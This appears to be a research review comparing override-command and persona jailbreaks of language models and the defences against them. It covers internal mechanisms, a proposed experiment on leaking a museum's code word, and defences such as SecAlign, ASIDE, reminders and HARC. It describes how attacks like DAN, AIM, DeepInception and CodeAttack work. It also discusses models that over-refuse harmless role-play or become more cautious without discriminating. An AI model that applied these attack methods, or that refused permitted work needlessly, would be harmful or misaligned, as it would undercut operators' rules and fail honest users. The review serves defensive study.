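### Why characters are harder to train away

A developer who also tried to teach a model the surface signs of persona attacks would have difficulty, because those signs are mostly the signs of fiction. Pretraining data contain many novels, scripts and forum games in which characters do things their authors would not, and a model must keep each character consistent to predict such text well. Some companies then train models further to stay in character for games or companion apps.

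Operators also assign personas for ordinary business reasons. Every system prompt that McCauley and colleagues wrote for IH-Benchmark contains a persona or a description of the operator's business, because real deployments usually do. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets operators give the model another name and personality, and OpenAI's rules allow the pirate voice described in the first section. A model that refused all personas would break these rules.

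Who assigns a character can matter a great deal. In Wei and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered none of 32 harmful requests when a user's message asked it to play an evil character, but it answered 53% when the system prompt assigned the same character. Training had apparently made the model more willing to accept a character from an operator, as the instruction hierarchy requires, but in accepting this one the model also violated its trained safety policy on about half the requests.

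Suppressing role-play altogether also blocks harmless requests. Wei and colleagues report that every role-play attack failed on Claude v1.3, although their table lists a 9% success rate for one of them. Claude also refused a harmless control request when it came with the same role-play prompts, so it seems to have learned to reject the role-play itself as well as harmful content. Anyone wanting help with a villain's dialogue would have met the same refusals.

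The same trade-off exists for override commands, but it is milder. Users may cancel their own earlier instructions, but a visitor seldom has a good reason to cancel the museum's, so a model that is suspicious of all such attempts will rarely disappoint an honest visitor. But if one story request in a thousand is an attack, a model that refuses them all turns away 999 honest visitors to stop one attacker. To do better, the model has to judge what the finished story would contain, and that judgement is hard for a short program to grade.

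### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues' persona selection model treats post-training as selecting the Assistant from the many characters a base model can simulate. Each training example then serves as evidence about the speaker. In the language of probability, if the model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, the weight on a character *c* changes roughly as

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) P(*c* | *x*).

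Characters who would have been likely to give that reply gain weight, together with all their other traits.

This would explain why narrow training can have broad effects. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey et al., 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it became deceptive and hostile to humans in unrelated conversations. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways. If the prompt openly asks for insecure code, a helpful programmer would write it too, so P(*y* | *x*, *c*) is high for both characters and the example is weak evidence of which one is speaking. Training with such explicit requests is called inoculation prompting. Anthropic compares the difference to that between learning to bully and playing a bully in a school play.

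The account suggests that developers can let a model play villains without making the Assistant villainous, as long as the training examples make clear that the model is playing a role. Lu and colleagues found that part of the Assistant Axis already exists in base models, which supports the claim that post-training starts from existing characters.

Marks and colleagues raise two doubts about their own account. Post-training may give a model goals or habits that belong to none of its characters, and as developers do more of it, the characters inherited from pretraining may matter less. Findings from earlier sections raise further doubts. Danilov and colleagues found that many Assistant features stay active under an assigned persona, which fits better with a model mixing characters than with it selecting one. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play prompts often worked without a persona. A defender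 of the account could reply that the scenario implied a character, but if any compliant reply can count as evidence of a compliant character, the account becomes hard to refute.

It also has little to say about override commands, which can succeed without any change of character.

### Fine-tuning on harmless tasks

If character and refusal were inseparable, training that changed one should change the other. In relevant experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues fine-tuned several open models on harmless material, such as school maths problems and legal questions, and compared six training objectives. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) does both. A fourth method adds a penalty for moving away from the original model, a fifth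 labels examples as safe or unsafe, and the sixth is inoculation prompting.

They then tried five jailbreaks, including a DAN prompt and a request to play an unrestricted assistant. After up to 50,000 tokens of training on maths, Llama-3.1-8B was about equally vulnerable to DAN under every objective. With more training, vulnerability rose fastest under supervised fine-tuning and DPO and stayed lowest under ORPO. At 800,000 tokens, jailbreaks succeeded 8.7% of the time against the ORPO model, which solved 60.0% of the maths problems, and 9.3% against the inoculated model, which solved 73.5%.

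The results are much less clear when averaged over all five attacks and all amounts of training. On maths, the method with the penalty for moving away had the highest attack success rate, 11.5%, compared with 8.5% for supervised fine-tuning. On the other three subjects, all six methods fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. Including the early stages of training in the average would blur a difference that appears late, but it would not by itself reverse the order. The training data also differed slightly, because DPO and ORPO used pairs that included unsafe replies. That can't fully explain ORPO's advantage, since DPO used such pairs too and did worse.

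The researchers tested separately for changes of character, using questions that measure Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic traits. After training on 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of maths, these traits had increased under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and inoculation prompting, but not measurably under ORPO or the penalty method. Inoculation prompting therefore kept jailbreaks relatively rare even though the model's answers about itself showed more of these traits. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting helps only when a prompt resembles the bad requests used in training. A model's apparent personality and its resistance to persona attacks can thus change separately, which is some evidence against the idea that refusal is simply one of the Assistant's traits.

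A museum that fine-tunes its guide only on facts about the collection could thus make the guide easier to jailbreak with a persona. The study did not test plain override commands, so it is unknown whether the same training would also make the guide less likely to follow the museum's rules.

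## Whether the two attacks work through one internal mechanism

Earlier experiments linked override commands and personas to different changes inside a model, but both attacks could exploit the same weakness. Three accounts of how the attacks are related each fit some of the evidence. Several studies have compared types of attack inside the same model, but none was designed to choose between these accounts.

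### One weakness, two failures or familiar wording

The context account traces both attacks to a single weakness. A model has to work out its situation from the text it receives, including who wrote each part, what kind of text it is and who speaks next. Role tags are only one clue, and often a weak one. If *z* is a possible situation, the probability of reply *y* to text *x* is

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) P(*z* | *x*),

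summed over every *z*. An override command makes it seem likelier that the writer may cancel the museum's rule. The night-guard request makes it seem likelier that a guard is about to speak. Both change P(*z* | *x*), using words that the attacker controls.

This would explain why style can outweigh tags, and why an emotional conversation can move a model away from its default character without any attack. But almost any effect of a prompt could count as a change in the inferred situation, so the account predicts nothing without the further assumption that the model infers speaker and situation together, so that changing one estimate also changes the other.

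On the two-failure account, the model separately determines whose instruction counts and which character or task is active. It can get either one right and the other wrong, as when the museum guide obeys a visitor's command in its usual polite voice. Personas assigned in the system prompt support this account because they can defeat a trained policy without anyone posing as a higher-ranking source. However, in the component test by Chowdhury and colleagues, a scenario and instructions often worked without a persona, so character and task may be separate problems too.

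The familiarity account attributes the difference between the two attacks mainly to training. A model resists attacks whose wording it has learned to recognise and complies with the rest. Override commands share a small vocabulary, which makes them easy to learn, whereas personas look like ordinary fiction. Some defences learn surface cues, which is direct evidence for this account. Ye and colleagues also cite tests in which human attackers succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores, as one would expect if those models had mainly learned the kinds of attack in the benchmarks. However, the account doesn't explain why the model complies with the attacks it fails to recognise, so it could be true alongside either of the other accounts.

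Success rates alone can't show whether the two attacks work through one internal mechanism, because a model that misidentifies who gave an instruction can produce the same reply as one that ignores the instruction hierarchy.

### Using one jailbreak's vector against another

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether the internal change caused by one jailbreak could be used to stop others. They collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type *j*, they took 282 requests with and without the jailbreak and averaged the difference in hidden states at the last token of the instruction:

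*v*ⱼ = (1/282) Σ (*h* with jailbreak − *h* without).

In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. As a control, the researchers built a vector from requests translated into Italian, which had not jailbroken the models, and it was much less similar to the others.

They then took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one type's vector from the hidden states at every token. The starting success rate was therefore 100%. The table shows the success rate after subtraction, averaged over all the types tested on each model.

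| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 4% | <1% | 0% | 4% |
| Evil confidant | 0% | 1% | <1% | 11% |
| Developer mode | 1% | 4% | 0% | Not tested |
| Average jailbreak vector, harmfulness direction removed | 48% | 40% | 30% | 7% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

AIM and evil confidant use persona framing. Developer mode is a hybrid that opens with an override command, and no jailbreak in the collection consists of an override command alone. An earlier version, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky's *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), gives results for individual pairs. In three models, the persona vectors cut the hybrid's success rate to 0%, and the hybrid's vector did the same to the personas. Each pair had 20 examples, so the true rates could be as high as about 17%. The hybrid also shares features with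 the personas, so its vector may have worked for reasons unrelated to the command.

The transfer between vectors is good evidence that different jailbreaks end in a similar internal state, but it leaves open whether they reach that state by the same route. The models refused nearly all the plain requests and answered most of the jailbroken ones, so each vector includes the difference between being about to refuse and being about to comply. Subtracting any of the vectors should therefore push the model towards refusal, however the jailbreak worked. This is a simpler explanation for the transfer than a single shared mechanism.

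To find what the jailbreaks share, Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction, the average difference between harmful and harmless questions, from each vector. The vectors then became much less effective on every model except MPT 7B, though they still worked better than random ones. Reduced harmfulness therefore seems to be a large part of what most of these jailbreaks have in common. But adding the same direction made the models refuse harmless questions, so it may represent refusal as well as harm. When the researchers built the direction from all the tokens of each question instead of only the last one, the jailbreaks reduced it less on every model except MPT 7B.

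Jailbreaks that lowered the harmfulness signal more did not always succeed more often. Evil confidant succeeded 96% of the time on Qwen with a modest drop in the signal, while jailbreaks that asked for poems lowered it more and succeeded 30% of the time. A persona can therefore work while much of the harmfulness signal remains, as the experiments on role-play suggested.

Subtracting the vectors also lowered Qwen's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by up to 16 points. Qwen had the best results in the table, but the subtraction may therefore have stopped some jailbreaks by damaging the model's ability to answer.

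### Predicting success on unseen attacks

If all jailbreaks changed the same feature, a probe trained on some of them should predict whether others succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 35 attack methods, 300 harmful requests and five open-weight models. They trained linear and non-linear probes on equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts, using the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

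For attack types in their training data, the probes predicted success with over 80% accuracy for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Accuracy on the left-out attack averaged below 70% in most cases and was often worse than guessing. Only the probes for Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning, did consistently better.

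Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. We would also expect their result if the probes had partly learned to recognise the attacks. If one attack succeeds 90 times in 100 and another 10 times, a probe that only identifies the attack will predict the outcome correctly 90% of the time, but it will have learned nothing useful about a third attack. The researchers acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

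Their steering experiment suggests that the probes detected at least one feature that matters for more than a single attack. They used the non-linear probes to shift hidden states towards predicted jailbreak success, then gave the models 100 harmful requests without a jailbreak. At its most effective, the shift nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. Shifting the states the other way reduced harmful answers more than a simple round of safety fine-tuning did. Since the requests contained no attack wording, the shift can't have worked only on features specific to particular attacks.

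Kirch and colleagues can therefore be right that the attacks take different routes, while Ball and colleagues are right that they reach a common end state. Both studies included AIM, which is a persona attack, and developer mode, which is a hybrid. AIM was the most successful attack on Ministral-8B, with a success rate over 90%, and developer mode was the most successful on Llama-3.1-8B, at 40%. But leaving out one attack at a time doesn't test whether personas resemble commands, because a probe tested on one persona may have been trained on another attack that also uses a character.

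### Two attention heads under seven attacks

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven jailbreaks on five Llama and Vicuna models, using probes for harmful content and measurements of individual attention heads. DeepInception is the closest of the seven to persona framing. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes it as using the model's capacity for personification and several layers of context. The researchers sort the seven jailbreaks into five categories, none of which corresponds to override commands. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN produce variations on existing jailbreaks, so their prompts may mix several techniques.

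To find the important heads, the researchers measured how much each head's output *o* favoured a typical refusal word over a typical word of agreement:

score = *o* · *w*(refusal) − *o* · *w*(agreement),

where each *w* is the vector that the model uses to score that word as the next token. In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for its contribution to refusals and another for its contribution to agreement. Vicuna-7B, which is a fine-tuned version of Llama, used heads in the same places. The table scales the refusal head to 1 for plain harmful requests and the agreement head to 1 for harmless ones.

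| Prompt | Llama-2-7B, refusal head | Llama-2-7B, agreement head | Vicuna-7B, refusal head | Vicuna-7B, agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| GCG (a computer-generated suffix) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| GPTFuzzer | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
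| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The jailbreaks that He, Wang and colleagues studied affect the same few components, but in combinations that vary with the attack and the model. The paper describes a general pattern in which jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, and DeepInception did both in Llama-2-7B. In the same model, GCG strengthened agreement but left refusal intact, and GPTFuzzer did nearly the reverse. In Vicuna-7B, GPTFuzzer did not suppress the refusal head.

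The attacks also differ in timing. In one DeepInception example, the refusal head showed little activity throughout the reply. In an AutoDAN example, the model began by refusing, and the refusal signal faded before the harmful content appeared.

The probe results were similar. In Llama-2-7B, the probes classified DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer, but AutoDAN prompts as harmful by the final layers. They classified most of the jailbreaks as safe in roughly the first ten layers. This is weak evidence that the jailbreaks all mislead the model at first, because the probes only approached 99% accuracy on ordinary prompts after about the tenth layer. He, Wang and colleagues also caution that a model may not use a distinction that a probe can detect.

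Across the five models, the probes' "safe" rating correlated with the combined change in the two heads at 0.64 to 0.79. The researchers present this as a link between how a jailbreak changes the representation of harm and how it affects refusal. Some of the correlation may come from the method, because they used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the heads.

The three projects therefore give the context account only limited support. They make plausible a shared final stage that can be reached in several ways. All three used harmful requests, so they tested policies learned in training. Override commands usually target an operator's rule, such as keeping a harmless code word secret, and the refusal signals in these studies may play no part in enforcing a rule like that.

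### An experiment that crosses the attacks and the interventions

A more direct test would give both attacks the same goal and change one internal property at a time. In the museum example, one visitor would use an override command and another the night-guard request to get the same code word. Researchers would run each attack unchanged, then with the hidden states of the visitor's message shifted towards those of operator text, and then with the model held near its default character. They would also replace familiar attack wording with unfamiliar wording that has the same meaning.

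| Account | Visitor's text resembles operator's | Model held near its default character | Less familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Both attacks succeed more often | Both succeed less often | Little change if the wording suggests the same speaker and situation |
| Two failures | Command succeeds more often, persona changes little | Persona succeeds less often, command changes little | Little change |
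| Familiarity | Little change in either | Little change in either | Both succeed more often |

Making the visitor's message look like the museum's own text is a better test than making it look like tool output. A well-trained guide would ignore a request for a scene in tool output, so the persona would fail whichever account is correct. The museum can cancel its own ban, so a command to cancel it should succeed much more often when it appears to come from the museum. The night-guard request doesn't ask the guide to cancel anything. On the two-failure account, its success should rise only when the guide notices the conflict and lets the apparently newer instruction win.

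The researchers might get an answer from the character condition before they count any code words. Activation capping sets a floor on the Assistant Axis. If a successful override command leaves the guide above that floor, capping will do nothing, and the command must have worked without moving the model away from its default character along that axis. If the command moves the guide below the floor and capping then protects the code word, that would support the context account. But the axis may also represent a general tendency to behave well, so the researchers would need to check that capping doesn't simply make the guide more obedient to its operator.

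If an intervention fails to change one attack, that means little unless it changes the attack it should affect. The speaker shift has to work on commands before its failure on personas counts as evidence, and capping has to work on personas before its failure on commands does. Testing random changes of the same size would show whether the steering was merely disrupting the model, and making ordinary requests for harmless scenes would show whether the guide could still write one.

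The main quantity for the speaker test is the difference between two changes:

*D* = (command with shift − command without) − (persona with shift − persona without).

Under the context account, *D* should be near zero if the shift affects both attacks equally. Under the two-failure account, it should be large and positive. With success rates near 50% and 200 independent conversations in each of the four groups, the 95% margin of error on *D* is about 14 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 1,540 conversations per group. The attacks should also start at similar success rates, since one that already works 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 points.

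None of the studies described so far ran this experiment. Ye and colleagues changed the apparent speaker of planted commands but not of persona requests. Lu and colleagues kept models near their default character during persona attacks but not during override commands. Chowdhury and colleagues varied the persona, scenario and instructions without changing the apparent speaker.

The two interventions have also worked on different models, so anyone running the crossed experiment would first have to get both working in one.

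## What defences stop and what they cost

Nobody has yet tested each of the two attacks with each of the two internal interventions, but defences offer some indirect evidence. The two-failure account would gain support if marking who wrote a text stopped override commands but left personas as effective as before. But most developers have tested their defences against only one of the attacks. The table covers one or two leading examples of each defence.

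| Defence | What it changes | Tests with override commands | Tests with persona framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to ignore instructions in data | The model's weights | Planted instructions in documents and tool output | None |
| Separate embeddings for data | How tokens enter the model | Attacks by users and in documents, of mixed types | No separate results |
| Written privilege labels | The prompt | None | None |
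| Reminders in the system prompt | The prompt | Direct requests to break a rule | None |
| Coupling harm recognition to refusal | The model's weights | None | One attack that uses nested fiction |
| Checks on the reply | Nothing in the model | No separate results | No separate results |

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ gives untrusted text its own message type, separate from the messages of the operator and the user. SecAlign then trains the model to respect that separation. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, illustrate the training with a user who wants a recipe for whatever dish the data names. The data say "omelette", followed by an unrelated question about the origins of yoga. The preferred reply *y*₊ is an omelette recipe, and the rejected reply *y*₋ answers the question about yoga. Training reduces

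−log σ( β [ log π(*y*₊ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₊ | *x*) − log π(*y*₋ | *x*)/π₀(*y*₋ | *x*) ] ),

where *x* is the whole prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, β sets the strength, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The expression falls as the model comes to favour the recipe over the yoga answer more than it originally did.

SecAlign's training examples always placed the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Llama-3.3-70B learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. One model trained with this placement returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. Li and colleagues had found a similar shortcut when they gave defended models two exam questions in a row.

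Chen and colleagues moved about half of the planted instructions to the start of the data and trained the model on its own replies instead of replies from an older model. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions obeyed (SEP, single documents) | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Planted instructions obeyed (AgentDojo, agents with tools) | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
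| Tasks completed with no attack (AgentDojo) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| Tasks completed with no attack (WASP, web browsing) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |

SecAlign's 0% on AgentDojo is less impressive than it looks, because the agent completes only 6.2% of its tasks. The jump to 84.5% is also unusual. Chen and colleagues trace it to two faults in the original Llama, which sometimes failed to call a tool or kept repeating calls, but they don't know why the training fixed them. The result for Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, is more typical. Its rate of obeying planted instructions on AgentDojo fell from 26.7% to 2.2%, and its task completion fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

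The training examples contained no override wording. Nine in ten had an ordinary instruction planted on its own, and the rest had a fake reply before the instruction, so the improvement can't come from memorising the usual override phrases. This counts against the familiarity account as a complete explanation, at least for instructions in documents.

Commercial models, by contrast, obeyed far more planted instructions on SEP than on AgentDojo. GPT-5 obeyed 52.6% on SEP and 0.2% on AgentDojo, and Gemini 3 Pro obeyed 74.6% and 2.3%. SEP plants innocuous extra tasks, whereas AgentDojo's attacks try to turn an agent against its user. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that these companies' defences depend partly on what an instruction asks for, not only on where it comes from. They may therefore miss a planted request for a museum's code word, which looks innocuous.

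Meta-SecAlign assumes an honest user, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or override commands that the user types. It should treat persona framing and override commands alike. Its training teaches the model to ignore any instruction in the data, including one planted on a web page that requests a night-guard scene. When a user types the same request, it arrives in a trusted message, where the training gives the model no reason to resist either framing.

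### Marking every token

A role tag comes before a passage, and the model has to carry the role forward to the tokens inside. Instructional segment embedding (ISE) instead marks the role on each token. A token enters the model as an embedding, a vector looked up in a table, and normally has the same embedding wherever it occurs. ISE adds a learned vector to that embedding to show the token's role.

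Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, rotate the embeddings of data instead. They split each embedding into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

(*a*, *b*) → (−*b*, *a*).

The rotation turns a pair (3, 1) in an instruction into (−1, 3) when the same token appears in data. It adds no parameters to learn, but the model needs further training to use it. That training used about 52,000 ordinary examples, with no attacks.

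The experiment covered six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, each trained in three versions. The standard version had role markers and a prompt explaining which parts were data. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Test | Attack comes from | Standard | ISE | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust | User | 45.2% | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Gandalf | User | 56.1% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| Purple | User | 73.1% | 75.4% | 70.3% |
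| RuLES | User | 72.1% | 75.3% | 72.1% |
| BIPIA, text | Document | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | Document | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, familiar type | Document | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, unfamiliar type | Document | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

ASIDE helped more against attacks in documents than against attacks by users, and scores on two of the four user-attack tests barely changed. The StruQ averages depend heavily on two models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama 2 7B barely improved on the familiar type of attack and did worse on the unfamiliar type.

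Marking which text is instruction and which is data at the embedding stage, as ISE does, does not ensure that later layers preserve the distinction. Linear probes separated the two perfectly at the embedding stage in both ISE and ASIDE models. In later layers, probe accuracy in ISE models fell to roughly the level of the standard model, while ASIDE models kept the highest accuracy throughout.

Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the marking itself protects the model. They took 1,000 prompts with an instruction planted in the data and gave only the planted words the embeddings of instructions. The model then carried out those instructions almost twice as often. The words were identical in both conditions, so the difference came from their apparent source. None of the published results separates personas from other attacks. A researcher could run the same test with a persona request,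 which would supply one of the missing parts of the crossed experiment.

The method would also need a third category to suit a chatbot. A museum's chatbot must answer visitors, so it can't treat their messages only as data, but those messages must not take priority over the museum's instructions. Zverev and colleagues studied only single exchanges in which every token is clearly either instruction or data. They suggest using further rotations for additional levels but did not test any.

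### Ranks written into the prompt

Agents can receive instructions from configuration files, several users and other agents at once, which may be too many sources for a fixed set of role tags to rank. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attach a number to each instruction and tell the model to follow the one with the lower number when two conflict. Their benchmark, from April 2026, has 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. About half are programming problems with conflicting style rules, such as different indentation widths. The rest adapt the instructions of 46 real agents.

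Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 13 models, passing 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored above 99% on tests with two levels.

The pass rates understate how well the models rank instructions, because a single broken rule fails the whole task. The programming problems have six winning style rules on average. A model that followed each of six rules 87% of the time, independently, would follow all six about 43% of the time (0.87⁶). The number of levels still clearly mattered. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points when Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning rules fixed and went from six levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts.

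The models also reacted to details that should make no difference. In a second format, the instruction with the higher number takes priority. Changing those numbers by up to three, while keeping their order, changed the result on 4% to 17% of the programming problems.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of the benchmark, so it measures whether a model can apply a ranking that nobody is trying to subvert. In deployment, the labels would make a new kind of override command possible. Because they are ordinary text, an attacker could try to forge one with a high rank. Software could remove labels from users' messages, but a plain sentence claiming high rank would remain, and some models accept such claims. Labels would help even less with the night guard. They can confirm that the museum's ban outranks a visitor's request, but the guide still has to notice that the finished scene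 would break the ban.

### Reminders and the readiness to refuse

An operator can add a reminder to the system prompt without retraining the model. If the model then refuses more attacks, the reminder may have helped it recognise them, or it may have made the model refuse more requests of every kind.

Suppose that 100 visitors try to get the code word and another 100 want harmless stories about the museum. The hit rate *H* is the share of attacks that the guide refuses, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns these into two separate measures:

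*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d*′ means the guide is better at telling attacks from harmless requests, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

| Guide | Attacks refused | Harmless requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
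| No reminder | 84 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reminder A | 93 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Reminder B | 93 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 3.0 | 0 |

Each reminder stops nine more attacks. With Reminder A, the guide also turns away 15 more honest visitors, because the reminder has only made it more cautious, while with Reminder B it turns away nine fewer honest visitors. The two reminders would score the same on a test that counted only successful attacks.

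In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth found that real system prompts mostly work like reminder A. They tested 13 models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look risky, using prompts with eight different priorities, such as refusing dangerous requests, asking for clarification or respecting the instruction hierarchy. They wrote each prompt at three levels of detail.

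More detailed prompts made the models more likely to refuse. The average *c* fell from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for prompts that also said what to do in doubtful cases. The average *d*′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41, which could be chance. By the formulas, these averages correspond to refusing about 75% of harmful requests and 4.6% of harmless ones with vague prompts, and about 80% and 5.8% with the most detailed prompts. Whether the prompt stressed refusing or answering affected *d*′ slightly and *c* much more. All 13 models were more likely to refuse when it stressed refusing.

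The evidence is thinner for the newest models because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests, while the open-weight models answered 850. The measure also counts a safe alternative as a failure to refuse. If someone asks for a villain's monologue that includes a working method of poisoning, the best reply may be the monologue without the method, but that reply would lower the hit rate.

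Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusal of plain requests, without override commands or personas, so it is uncertain how far their result extends to attacks. In IH-Benchmark, stronger system prompts made models keep the operator's rules more often when users asked directly for a violation. Part of that rise may come from models getting better at telling attacks from honest requests. A model reminded about override attempts can look for text that seldom appears in honest requests. A reminder to beware of stories is more likely to act like reminder A, because most harmless stories share the feature it warns about.

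Reminders can also encourage replies other than refusal. Prompts that stressed asking for clarification raised the share of replies that did so from 32.3% to 47.4%. A guide that is unsure about a visitor's story could ask what the story is for, which inconveniences an honest visitor less than a refusal does.

### Coupling harm recognition to refusal

Earlier experiments suggested that a model in a role-play often registers the harm in a request but doesn't refuse. The method in *HARC* trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to rise together. The researchers first measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B under several jailbreaks. With "Do Anything Now" prompts, the harmfulness signal was present at the end of the request, but the refusal signal was suppressed just before the reply. Both signals were strong again once the model began to answer, but by then it was already complying.

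In training, the researchers measure *p*ₕ and *p*ᵣ, the cosine similarities between the model's hidden states and the harmfulness and refusal directions. For a harmful prompt, training reduces

max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *m* is the level that both signals should reach. If *m* were 0.5 and a prompt had *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1, the first term would be 0 and the second 0.4, so training would push only the refusal signal up. For a harmless prompt, training pushes both signals down to zero or below. The researchers apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions measured there. Two further terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and keep its replies to harmless ones close to the original model's.

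The closest test of persona framing used DeepInception, an attack that nests one fictional scene inside another. The table compares the attack's success rate with the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones.

| Training | DeepInception, Llama-3.1-8B | DeepInception, Qwen2.5-7B | Harmless refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless refused, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
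| None added | 24.5% | 63.7% | 10.9% | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.9% | 33.9% |
| RepBend (reshapes hidden states more broadly) | 0.0% | 0.3% | 87.8% | 100.0% |
| Coupling | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

RepBend stopped the attack by making the models refuse nearly everything that looked risky. Coupling stopped almost as many attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests than the original models did. It also kept DeepInception's success rate below 1% on Llama-3.1-70B.

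It is less clear how much of this comes from linking the two signals. Training on refusal examples alone, with the same data, cut the attack success rate to 9.0% on both models, which is most of the fall. Coupling's advantage over this training was larger on harmless requests, but the refusal-only version lacked the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's, and that could explain much of the difference.

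The researchers' internal measurements covered "Do Anything Now" prompts but not DeepInception. He, Wang and colleagues found that probes in Llama-2-7B classified DeepInception prompts as safe in every layer. If the newer models represent these prompts the same way, the prompts would contain little harm signal to couple, and the protection would have to come from the penalties on the reply or from the refusal examples.

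Coupling worked poorly on CodeAttack, which hides a request inside computer code and leaves both signals weak. The attack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. The researchers explain that coupling strengthens an existing harm signal but cannot create one. It would therefore do little to protect the museum's code word. The model hasn't learned to treat giving away a code word as harmful, so there is no signal to connect to refusal, whether the visitor uses an override command or a night guard persona.

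Other defences against role-play have similar gaps. Activation capping keeps a model near its default character, but its developers did not test it on override commands. Qin and colleagues base their defence on moral disengagement, the psychological theory they used to classify excuses in reasoning traces. The most common excuse was staying faithful to the character, but honest role-play also requires this, and the excuse sometimes appeared in traces where the model did not go on to comply. A defence that treated the excuse as a warning sign would need further evidence to distinguish a villain's speech from usable instructions.

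### Checking the reply

The museum could run a short program that searches every finished reply for the code word and blocks any that contains it. Because the program checks only the reply, it would stop leaks from the override command and the night-guard scene equally well, provided the word appeared in its normal form. An invented code word would cause almost no false alarms, but if the word were "lantern", the program would block every harmless answer that mentioned the museum's lanterns.

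Classifiers for harmful content have no single word to search for. By the formula above, the error rates of the MLCommons judge correspond to a *d*′ of only about 1.3. That judge scored replies to jailbreaks for a benchmark, and a company's production filter may do better. Maple and colleagues also found narrative replies harder to judge, so a filter may be less accurate on the replies that personas tend to produce.

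A detector could monitor the model's internal signals as it replies. In *HARC*, these signals were nearly the same for replies to "Do Anything Now" prompts as for other harmful replies, even though the prompts had suppressed refusal. The detector might therefore catch a persona jailbreak that had passed an earlier check, but it would probably miss CodeAttack, whose replies showed only a weak signal.

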